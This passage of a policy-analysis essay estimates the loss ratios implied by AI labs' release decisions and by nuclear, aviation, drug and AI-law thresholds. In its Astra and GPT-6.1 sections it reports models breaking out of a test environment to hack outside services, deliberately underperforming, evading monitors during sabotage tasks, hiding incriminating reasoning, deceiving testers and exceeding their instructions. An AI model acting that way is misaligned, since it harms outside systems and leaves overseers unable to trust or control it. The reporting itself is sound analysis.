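OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on the web. As a precaution, it rated the agent High for biology without firm evidence that the agent had reached that level. Axios' *Future OpenAI models likely to pose "high" cybersecurity risk, it says* mentions the rating. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company's models were already approaching the High threshold in June 2025, and that it responded with stronger safeguards, wider testing and extra security.

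Because a High rating doesn't prevent release, its main drawbacks for OpenAI were the expense of building and running the required safeguards and any legitimate biology questions those safeguards blocked. OpenAI had probably spent part of that money before it rated the agent. Like Anthropic's decision, this one shows only that the company thought its protections were worth modest drawbacks.

### What a cheap safeguard reveals

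Suppose, as in the earlier three-option example, that a needless delay costs $5 billion, and that safeguards cost $0.5 billion and remove 90% of the loss from a dangerous model. A developer that sees a 5% chance of danger should add the safeguards if the loss they prevent on average (0.05 × 0.9 × the loss from a missed danger) exceeds $0.5 billion. This is true if a missed danger costs more than about $11 billion, so *L* could be as low as 2.2.

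If the developer delays the model even though the safeguards are available, it must expect to lose less from delay ($4.75 billion) than from gating ($0.5 billion plus 0.05 × 0.1 × the loss from a missed danger). That holds only if a missed danger costs at least $850 billion, which means *L* is at least 170.

The table gives the lowest *L* that would justify each action. All the inputs are assumed.

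| Assumed chance of danger | Add safeguards | Delay when no safeguards are available | Delay when safeguards are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 99 | 890 |
| 5% | 2.2 | 19 | 170 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4 | 35 |

The choice to add safeguards rather than delay release also implies a maximum *L*. If the chance of danger is assumed to be 5%, the 2025 decisions would be consistent with any *L* between 2.2 and 170. The minimum falls to 0.2 if the safeguards cost only $50 million to switch on, which is plausible for a company that has already built them.

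The highest *L* at which a company should gate a model rather than delay it depends on how well the safeguards work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers did not cover its contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. If gaps like this cut the safeguards' effectiveness from 90% to 50%, the maximum *L* at a 5% chance of danger would fall from 170 to 34. A company with an *L* of 100 should then have delayed the model, but would have gated it because it believed the safeguards were still 90% effective. Contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous members of the public, so the actual loss of protection may have been much smaller.

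### The August 2026 pause on Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in the first, still unreleased model of Astra, its most capable line. A Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI based its announcement on expert assessments and a few days of internal test results.

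The announcement came soon after a serious accident. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models other than Astra broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. The Hugging Face incident also led it to halt some reinforcement learning for two weeks and delay its largest planned run until 28 August. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* notes that these measures were not a freeze. Smaller training runs and most research and product work continued.

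OpenAI's reason was that its framework requires safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, and that it wanted its monitoring, alignment and security to stay ahead of the risks. The new rules took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays in frontier research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

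By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. The model scored perfectly on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn known software flaws into attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones. While taking it, the model discovered and used two unknown flaws. In a separate assessment, it broke out of a web browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer.

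Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. The company was now more certain that the model had the dangerous ability than when it had paused, so the decision must have depended on the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities, and warned other users that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work.

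The delay gives a lower bound on *L* and the release gives an upper bound, but calculating either requires assumed probabilities of an attack. Suppose that releasing Astra on 7 August would have carried a 1% chance of a severe attack, and that four weeks of work cut this to 0.2%. The work was worthwhile if the loss from an attack would be at least 125 times the loss from the delay. If another delay with the same loss would have removed the remaining 0.2%, releasing the model made sense only if the loss from an attack would be at most 500 times the loss from that delay. If the chance of an attack were instead 10% before the work and 2% after it, *L* would be between 12.5 and 50.

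In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding security systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 56% of the time. But some of the evidence about the safeguards was unfavourable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI still relied on monitoring as a second layer of protection and used it whenever outside users had the model use tools, although this took significant computing power. A high estimate of how much loss the safeguards would prevent should therefore be lowered somewhat, because a model might learn to hide from them.

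### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) writes that it was expected to be a major advance in handling tasks without human help. But in tests, the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back.

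On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe both inside the company and in users' hands (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent, which helps it finish long tasks, but that OpenAI had to weigh that gain against unauthorised behaviour.

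GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so the decision delayed OpenAI's new top model by 17 to 47 days, depending on when in October it would have launched GPT-6.1. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, so they missed only GPT-6.1's improvements over it. OpenAI may also have wasted part of what it spent on training.

Withholding a model usually reveals the most about a developer's assumed loss ratio, because the developer has rejected gated release as well as full release. Under the earlier assumptions, including a 5% chance of danger and safeguards that remove 90% of the loss, OpenAI's decision to shelve the model would imply an *L* of at least 170. But a deceptive model may evade monitoring, and if safeguards would remove only half of the loss, the minimum falls to 34. The chance of danger may also have been far above 5%, since the tests had already found bad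 behaviour. At 50%, with the weaker safeguards, *L* need only be 1.6. Almost any developer would withhold a model under those assumptions, and OpenAI would have revealed much more about its *L* by withholding a model that had done well in its tests.

The release of GPT-6.2 supports the view that OpenAI objected to the earlier model's behaviour and not to its level of ability. OpenAI did not wait for a less capable model. It rated GPT-6.2 Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology, chemistry and AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) evaluates deception separately. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI had also extended monitoring since July to most uses of its models, though some of this monitoring was already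 in place for GPT-6 Astra.

The version numbers don't show whether OpenAI retrained GPT-6.1 or went back to an earlier model. Some of the wait may have gone into correcting deception, and some into development that would have happened anyway.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

In Anthropic's Risk Reports, by contrast, the company acknowledges a risk and carries on. The second report, published on 14 August 2026, covers February to mid-July. Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, says the company also rated the risk from automated research "low", but with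 less confidence than before because models had reached the top of its best tests.

When Anthropic introduced the reports, it said they would "quantify risk", but it gives its overall ratings in words. The analysis behind the ratings varies in rigour. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the misalignment argument as formalised and the arguments about automated research and weapons as less so. The wording of the ratings has changed little since October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from misaligned actions "very low, but not fully negligible".

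"Very low" and "low" can each mean a wide range of probabilities. If "very low" means 0.1% and "low" means 1%, a company that keeps deploying its models is acting as if *L* were at most 999 when the rating is "very low" and at most 99 when it is "low". Continuing after the August rating of "low" would then reduce the upper limit on *L* about tenfold. But if "low" means 0.1%, the August decision would be compatible with an *L* as high as 999.

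METR, an outside reviewer, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February report did not adequately support its rating of "very low". The rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. If Anthropic underestimated the risk, its decision to continue may reflect a mistaken probability rather than a low *L*.

To justify the risks, Anthropic described three kinds of benefit in the February report: especially beneficial uses of AI, making safety practices practical for others to adopt, and informing the world about the technology. The section is about four pages long, and the overall weighing of risks and benefits takes up less than a page.

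These benefits come from Anthropic's position as a frontier company, and delaying one model would lose only part of them. Suppose that position is worth $100 billion, a delay would lose 5% of it, and a missed danger costs $500 billion. Dividing the $500 billion by the full $100 billion gives an *L* of 5 and a threshold of 17%. Dividing it by the $5 billion lost to the delay gives an *L* of 100 and a threshold of 1%. Using the full value of staying in business to justify releasing a particular model can therefore make the release look far more reasonable than it is.

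Anthropic also disclosed that it does not plan to release an internal "Model 2", which is apparently more powerful than its best Mythos model. Outsiders can't infer anything about *L* from this without knowing the reason, since a company may keep a model internal because it is too expensive to run for customers.

### Two responses to similar evidence

OpenAI and Anthropic had seen similar warning signs by August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic found evidence that its models had breached real systems during tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models in cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI paused some of its work, while Anthropic insisted that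 its safety measures were solid enough to continue.

Two companies with the same loss ratio, *L*, could disagree in this way, so the disagreement doesn't show that OpenAI's ratio is higher. In the three-option example, where *L* is 100, a developer facing a 5% chance of danger should gate its model if the safeguards remove 90% of the loss and delay it if they remove 50%. Different levels of confidence in their safeguards would be enough to explain the companies' choices. The eleven-month gap in its classifiers that Anthropic disclosed in the same Risk Report is a reason to doubt the more confident position.

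### Other motives for restraint

A company may hold a model back for reasons unrelated to the harm it could do. Both companies were preparing to go public (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026), and another hacking incident could have frightened investors. The US government was also applying pressure. In June it had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and give customers access one by one (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the shelving of GPT-6.1 a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

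These motives reduce the net cost of restraint, so restraint is weaker evidence of how much harm the company feared. Suppose a developer sees a 5% chance of danger and can only release or delay. If a delay costs $2 billion in profit, choosing to delay implies that the developer puts the loss from a missed danger at $38 billion or more. If the delay also saves $1.5 billion by avoiding lawsuits and bad publicity, the net cost is only $0.5 billion, and the implied minimum loss falls to $9.5 billion.

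How the news came out is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives. OpenAI gave its August announcement to Axios first (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), as a company seeking credit for caution might do. But it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it, which is less consistent with seeking publicity. Product quality is harder to separate from safety in the case of GPT-6.1, because customers also dislike a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions.

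The legal motive is strongest for the August pause. *OpenAI tightens controls*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, notes that Congress was considering an AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July after the Hugging Face incident. California already required OpenAI to follow its own framework, so once OpenAI decided to treat Astra as potentially Critical, it had little freedom to continue without stronger safeguards. To that extent, the pause reflects the loss ratio implied by the rule OpenAI wrote in April 2025, and its leaders may not have weighed the losses again.

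## How regulators have justified thresholds and assigned the burden of proof

AI companies rarely explain why they accept the risks they do. Nuclear and aviation regulators have had to justify their limits, in Britain's case after public inquiries. They mostly compared the new risk with risks that people already lived with, and did not weigh the harm of wrongly allowing something against the harm of wrongly blocking it. Researchers studying drug approval did weigh these two errors, and found that the best standard of evidence differs more than twentyfold between diseases.

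### Britain's nuclear limits

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish the levels of nuclear risk it considered tolerable. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which explains the limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year that Britain still uses.

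HSE first found that the highest risk of death that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted was about 1 in 1,000 a year. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more. People who live near a reactor have not chosen its risk, so HSE thought their limit should be at least ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000 a year, which was also about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. For the lower limit, HSE looked for a risk that people ignore. It chose 1 in a million a year, which is similar to the risk of electrocution at home. HSE judged that a risk this small does not change how people behave if they get some benefit and someone takes proper precautions.

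The factor of ten is a judgement, and Michael Barnes, who led the Hinkley Point inquiry, disagreed with the result and proposed 1 in 100,000 instead. In its 1992 revision, HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for any large industrial plant but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations. HSE did not calculate this benchmark from costs, but chose it partly because new stations could broadly achieve it.

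The upper limit applies however much good a plant does, which keeps a few neighbours from carrying a large risk for everyone else's benefit. At the $10 million that US agencies put on a life, a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death amounts to an expected loss of $1,000 a year for each neighbour, and a 1 in a million risk amounts to $10. A plant could be worth far more than that to the country and still exceed the limit. The loss ratio doesn't protect neighbours in this way, because it adds up losses without regard to who bears them.

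A limit on each person's risk also does little to restrict how many people could die at once. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, has a separate limit for accidents that kill 100 people or more. A site's total risk of such accidents should be below 1 in 100,000 a year, and inspectors need not press for improvements once it is below 1 in 10 million.

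None of these numbers is legally binding. ONR traces them to arguments made at public inquiries and to government policy statements. Under the draft, a plant that exceeds an upper limit may keep running if its operator shows that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term. Inspectors should then ask for a plan to reduce the risk as quickly as possible, or consider shutting the plant down.

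### The US nuclear safety goals

American regulators long judged that reactors posed "no undue risk" without saying how much risk remained. That changed after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. The commission's advisory committee drafted the first trial safety goals in 1980.

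The committee compared nuclear power with coal, whose pollution kills an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated. For the same amount of nuclear electricity, the committee proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two. This comparison includes the loss from a false alarm, which the British limits leave out. If a utility would burn coal instead, refusing a safe reactor leads to deaths from pollution as well as financial losses.

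The committee also proposed a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2 to give somewhat more weight to accidents that kill many people at once. If the coefficient is used as an exponent, 1,000 early deaths in one accident count as much as about 4,000 deaths in separate accidents. A rule like the Dutch one, which squares the number of deaths, would count them as a million separate deaths.

The commission adopted two numerical objectives for a trial period in 1983 and issued its final policy in 1986. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within 50 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. If other accidents kill 5 in 10,000 people a year, the first objective allows a risk of 1 in 2 million a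 year.

The commission wanted a risk too small to add significantly to the risks of everyday life. It chose 0.1%, though many other fractions would also fit that description, and many people in the industry argued for 1%. The commission did not base its choice on an estimate of the losses from closing safe plants and running dangerous ones, which could have helped it choose between the two figures.

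It did include a cost test for safety improvements, which valued each person-rem of radiation avoided at $1,000. A person-rem is a unit of total radiation dose across everyone exposed. Under the 1982 proposal, the test would have applied even to plants that met the goals, so their operators might still have had to make cheap improvements. The 1983 version ended the analysis once a plant met all the objectives. That change reduced needless spending but also meant forgoing some improvements that would have been worth their cost.

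The policy statement was not a regulation, but it influenced the rules for when the NRC may order changes to existing plants. Koessler and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI, in which a risk limit shapes more practical requirements.

Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, argued in 1981 that a utility's wish to protect its investment could constrain it more than the public's demands. He still wanted regulators to set standards for features that protect the public but not the plant, such as containment buildings and remote sites. AI developers have similarly mixed incentives. A company has strong commercial reasons to stop a model from deleting customers' files, but weaker ones to stop it from helping a stranger build a weapon.

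### One in a billion flight hours

The US aviation limit that Koessler and colleagues cite dates from 1988, and regulators derived it from the accident record. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators reasoned that new designs should do no worse, which allows one such accident per 10 million flight hours from all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that total.

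The assumption of 100 failures was arbitrary, and assuming 10 would have produced a limit of one in 100 million. One in a billion is the limit for a single type of failure, so comparing it with the total risk from an AI model sets a standard about 100 times too strict.

This method needs a long record of accidents and a level of safety that passengers already accept. Developers of frontier models have neither for catastrophic harms. Regulators could still divide the total acceptable risk among its causes. If a government accepted a 1% yearly chance of an AI catastrophe and identified ten independent routes to one, it could allow each route about 0.1%.

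### The British test of gross disproportion

Between Britain's two limits, an operator must reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". The courts decided in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949) that an employer may reject a practicable safety measure only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE has no formula for "gross", but inspectors start from figures it gave to the Sizewell B inquiry. For risks to workers, costs may be up to three times the benefits. For risks to the public, the factor is two when the risk is low and ten when it is high. Under UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a measure is not worth doing if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds this "disproportion factor".

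The factor is applied to a benefit that has already been multiplied by the probability of the accident, so it differs from a loss ratio, although both favour safety by a stated multiple. Suppose a safety system costs £3 million and would certainly prevent an accident that does £1 billion of harm. If the accident has a 0.1% chance of happening, the expected benefit is £1 million, a third of the cost. A factor of 3 is then just enough to require the operator to install the system.

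The loss ratio for the same decision is far larger. If an accident would otherwise happen, leaving the system out loses £997 million more than installing it, while installing it needlessly loses £3 million. *L* is therefore 332, and the probability threshold for installing the system is 0.3%. The disproportion factor treats the accident as three times as harmful, which roughly triples *L* and lowers the threshold to 0.1%. Someone who mistook the factor for *L* would calculate a threshold of 25%, and would leave the system out whenever the accident was less likely than that.

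A government could apply such a factor to AI safeguards to allow for losses that companies tend to understate. ONR also holds every operator to the same standard, regardless of what the operator can afford. Under that rule, an AI company could not justify weak safeguards by citing a small budget.

In 2011, a judge in the UK's highest court called the test an "unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute (Nail, 2025, *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*). The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) argues that nuclear practice has become too cautious. Guidance sets a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation dose from a nuclear site, while the average person receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. The government thinks this target leads regulators to impose expensive upgrades that bring no health benefit. It planned to define "grossly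 disproportionate" in law and to let ONR consider growth, climate and national security.

The government wants more reactors, so it has a reason to find the rules too strict. But Britain has not completed a commercial reactor since 1995, and a system that blocks low-carbon power does harm, even if regulation explains only part of the delay. The lower limits are meant to show inspectors where they can stop, but companies can easily come to feel obliged to meet them. In its draft, ONR now calls these limits "regulatory focus levels" and says that nobody should treat them as targets.

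### Disease-specific standards for drug approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually wants evidence strong enough that a useless drug would have had at most a 2.5% chance of producing it. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the false-approval rate that would minimize expected harm to patients in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* Here a missed danger means approving a useless drug with side effects, and a false alarm means rejecting an effective one.

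An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, sets out the details. A drug either has a fixed benefit or has side effects and no benefit, and the two are equally likely before the trial. The researchers measured harm on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). Approving a useless drug costs each patient 0.07, the average severity of the adverse effects of medical treatment. Rejecting an effective one costs each patient the severity of the disease, which they calculated from American data:

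severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) ÷ (deaths + people living with the disease)

The trial also causes harm, because a useless drug hurts the participants who take it and each extra participant delays an effective drug for everyone. With 1,000 people in each of the trial's two groups, the delay does 4% as much harm as rejecting the effective drug. The researchers chose the trial size and the approval cutoff together to minimize the total expected harm.

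The table gives some of their results. Dividing 0.07 by the severity of the disease gives *L*.

| Disease | Severity | *L* | People in each group | Best false-approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 0.10 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 0.14 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 0.26 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 0.58 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
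| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.4 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The 2019 article gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

For pancreatic cancer, an *L* of 0.10 means the regulator should approve a drug unless it is at least 91% sure that the drug is useless. A patient who will otherwise die soon loses little by trying a drug that fails. Prostate cancer is much less severe on average, so side effects matter more.

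Trial size, as well as the loss ratio, can move the best false-approval rate away from 2.5%. A larger trial separates useful drugs from useless ones more clearly, so the regulator can reduce both errors. With 2,414 people in each group, the best false-approval rate would be 1.5% even if the two errors were equally bad. Trial size therefore accounts for most of the gap between 2.5% and the 1.2% for prostate cancer, while the loss ratio accounts for most of the rise to 27.9% for pancreatic cancer.

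Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated what kind of disease the usual trial standard, a 2.5% false-approval rate and a 90% chance of detecting an effective drug, would be best for. It would affect about 17,500 people and have a severity of only 0.02. By their figures, the standard treats approving a useless drug as about three times as bad as rejecting an effective one, which is hard to defend for a fatal disease with no treatment.

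The result for pancreatic cancer is probably too permissive, though, because the model assumes that rejecting an effective drug harms patients as much as the disease itself, as if the drug were a cure. If the drug removed only a tenth of that harm, false rejection and false approval would be about equally bad, and the best false-approval rate in a trial of the same size would be about 8%, still three times the usual limit.

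The FDA has not moved far from a fixed false-approval rate. Its draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with prior evidence, lists calibration to the conventional rate as its first approach to trial design, according to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog. A fixed rate keeps companies from arguing that the disease they treat deserves a looser standard. But it hides the judgement that Isakov and colleagues make explicit, and patients with different diseases have good reasons to want different rates.

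An AI regulator would face the same choice between one standard for every model and several standards suited to the harm.

### Damage figures in AI law

AI laws quantify very large harms but set no limit on their probability. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of behaviour, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or the model's escape from its developer's control.

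The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. At $10 million a life, New York's 100 deaths equal its damage figure, while California's 50 deaths equal only half of its property damage figure.

The statute's numbers, such as 50 deaths, determine which harms it covers. A probability threshold would also specify how likely such a harm may be before the developer must hold a model back. One model might have a 10% chance of causing a $1 billion loss and another a one in a million chance of causing the same loss, but the statute gives no figure for the point at which a risk becomes "material". Changing 50 deaths to 100 would change which harms are covered without making the developer any more or less sure that a model is safe.

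These figures are only minimums, like the harms defined in company policies, so they don't determine *L* either. A pandemic that killed millions would meet the same definition as an incident that killed 51, and the statutes don't quantify the loss from delay.

The RAISE Act's original text came closer to setting a threshold, since it would have prohibited releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. American courts often judge whether a risk was reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability and size of the harm it would prevent, the same comparison as in the expected-loss rule with a disproportion factor of one. New York's governor agreed to amendments that brought the act closer to California's law before signing it in December 2025.

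SB 53 requires companies to publish a framework and report serious incidents. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as a way to produce evidence for later policies, and say that it should not be the last word on AI regulation. That is a sensible reason to leave out a numerical limit at first. In the meantime, each company decides what probability of harm is too high.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models goes further by requiring companies that sign it to set and justify criteria for whether each systemic risk is acceptable. A company may proceed only if the risk is acceptable after allowing for a safety margin. Otherwise it must act, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withholding it. Ziosi and colleagues explain that standard risk management also sets such criteria at the planning stage, before anyone has analysed the risk.

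Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice write their own criteria for acceptable risk. One signatory might accept a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe and another only one in a million. Neither would have to state that number, because the code requires risk tiers based mainly on capabilities. European regulators can challenge a weak justification, but the code sets no numerical limit they could hold a company to.

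### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the burden of proof decides the outcome. A British nuclear reactor cannot run without a licence, and its operator has to produce a safety case, so the reactor stays shut if its safety is in doubt. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to get permission to deploy a model, so the model stays on the market despite similar doubts unless the developer's own framework rules that out.

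By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

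Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill that instead put the burden of proof on the government. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the government could block a model under the draft only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In June, Anthropic had publicly asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models and to fine companies in proportion to their global revenue, according to *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026). The power to block models can be very hard to use, depending on what the government must prove.

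| Rule | Who must show what | If the evidence is inconclusive | Error it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear licensing | The operator shows that the plant is safe | The plant stays shut | False alarm |
| EU code of practice | The company finds the risk acceptable by its own criteria | The company should not proceed | False alarm, if the criteria are strict |
| California's SB 53 | The company publishes a framework and follows it | The company may release, if its framework allows | Missed danger |
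| MONITOR Act | The company obtains approval | The model waits | False alarm |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The government shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk | The model stays available | Missed danger |

The burden of proof, like a rule-out standard, doesn't by itself fix the probability threshold. Suppose an approval agency insists on being 95% sure that a model is safe, which suits an *L* of 19, and a court blocks a model only if the chance of catastrophe is above 20%, which suits an *L* of 4. The agency would reject a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the court would allow it. But a court might decide that a 1% chance of a pandemic is a "catastrophic risk", and an agency might approve anything that passed a simple test. The strictness of either bill would depend on how officials and judges read its key words.

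Imminence is the harder requirement to meet. If criminals needed a year to use an ability that a model gave them, a court could find the danger real but not imminent. If the developer had published the model's weights, an order issued after the danger was obvious could not recall the copies.

The main argument for requiring approval is that the company has the evidence. It knows how it trained the model and what its tests found, so a government that carried the burden of proof would have to rely on the company for the information to make its case. The company also bears only a fraction of the harm from a bad release. Putting the burden on the company gives it a reason to run better tests, because uncertainty then costs it money. Nuclear and drug regulation rely on the same reasoning.

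One argument for making the government prove danger is that regulators have an incentive to be too cautious. The public sees the victims of a model that an agency approved, but rarely notices the patients whom a delayed model would have helped. An agency that fears blame will therefore act as if *L* were higher than it is. Britain's complaint about its nuclear rules is consistent with this. Having to prove danger to an independent court would also make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked, which the AI Futures Project feared. Finally, a company may be unable to prove that its model is safe. By the earlier calculations, ruling out a rare harm can take hundreds of thousands of test prompts, so a strict agency might never approve anything.

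Anthropic sells models, so a default that favours release suits its business. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill then before Congress. They also had reason to object to a provision that would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite that provision because the wording was "not precise enough". None of the three congressional proposals would override stronger state laws.

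Whether approval or court action is the better default depends partly on how many models are dangerous. Suppose, using invented figures, that a review costs $1 billion in lost time for each safe model, and that the agency wrongly holds back one safe model in ten at a further cost of $5 billion each. Approval then costs an average of $1.5 billion per safe model, while court action costs safe models nothing. Suppose also that approval stops 80% of dangerous models and court action stops only 30% in time. If each missed danger costs $500 billion, approval prevents an average of $250 billion more harm per dangerous model. It is then the better rule if more than about 0.6% of models are dangerous.

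If the government could act faster in court and stop 70% of dangerous models in time, requiring approval would prevent only an extra $50 billion in losses per dangerous model, and would be worthwhile only if at least about 3% of models were dangerous. Quick access to a company's test results would help the government act faster, whichever side had the burden of proof. The SAFE AI Act, the third congressional proposal, would provide some of that access by placing government evaluators inside AI companies.

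## Methods for eliciting a loss ratio from people

Companies and regulators have mostly set their standards without asking the public how it weighs the two errors. Past decisions give only loose bounds on *L*, so anyone who wants a usable figure has to ask people for one. Researchers in medicine and economics use several kinds of question to do this. The table converts an invented answer to each kind into a loss ratio, where a false alarm is a needless three-month delay.

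| Method | Question | Sample answer | *L* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct trade-off | How many needless delays would you accept to avoid one missed danger? | 50 | 50 | 2.0% |
| Indifference probability | At what chance of danger would release and delay be equally good? | 0.5% | 199 | 0.5% |
| Swing weighting | How many points is it worth to undo each loss? | 120 for a missed danger, 4 for a false alarm | 30 | 3.2% |
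| Discrete choice | Which of these two release plans do you prefer? | Choices imply that one percentage point of danger is as bad as six months of delay | 200 | 0.5% |
| Willingness to pay | What would you pay to avoid each loss? | $50 to cut the chance of an attack by 1 in 1,000, and $100 to avoid the delay | 500 | 0.2% |

### What each method asks and returns

The direct trade-off is the quickest method because the answer is *L* itself. Cancer researchers use a version of it to study screening, where a false positive sends a healthy person for more tests. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening* reviews a US survey of 479 people, in which 80% would accept at least 100 false positives for each life saved, 63% at least 500 and 37% at least 10,000. The median answer was therefore between 500 and 10,000.

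The probability at which a person is indifferent is the threshold *p*\*, so *L* is (1 − *p*\*)/*p*\*. Medical researchers elicit this probability with a question called a standard gamble. *Risk willingness in multiple system atrophy and Parkinson’s disease understanding patient preferences* reports answers from 49 people with multiple system atrophy and 38 with Parkinson's, both degenerative brain diseases. The patients imagined a treatment that would either cure them or kill them suddenly. Those with multiple system atrophy would accept a median 1% risk of death, which makes dying 99 times as bad as missing the cure. But the middle half of their answers ran from 0.001% to 25%, which correspond to *L* values of about 100,000 and 3. The median for Parkinson's patients was 0.055%, an *L* of about 1,800.

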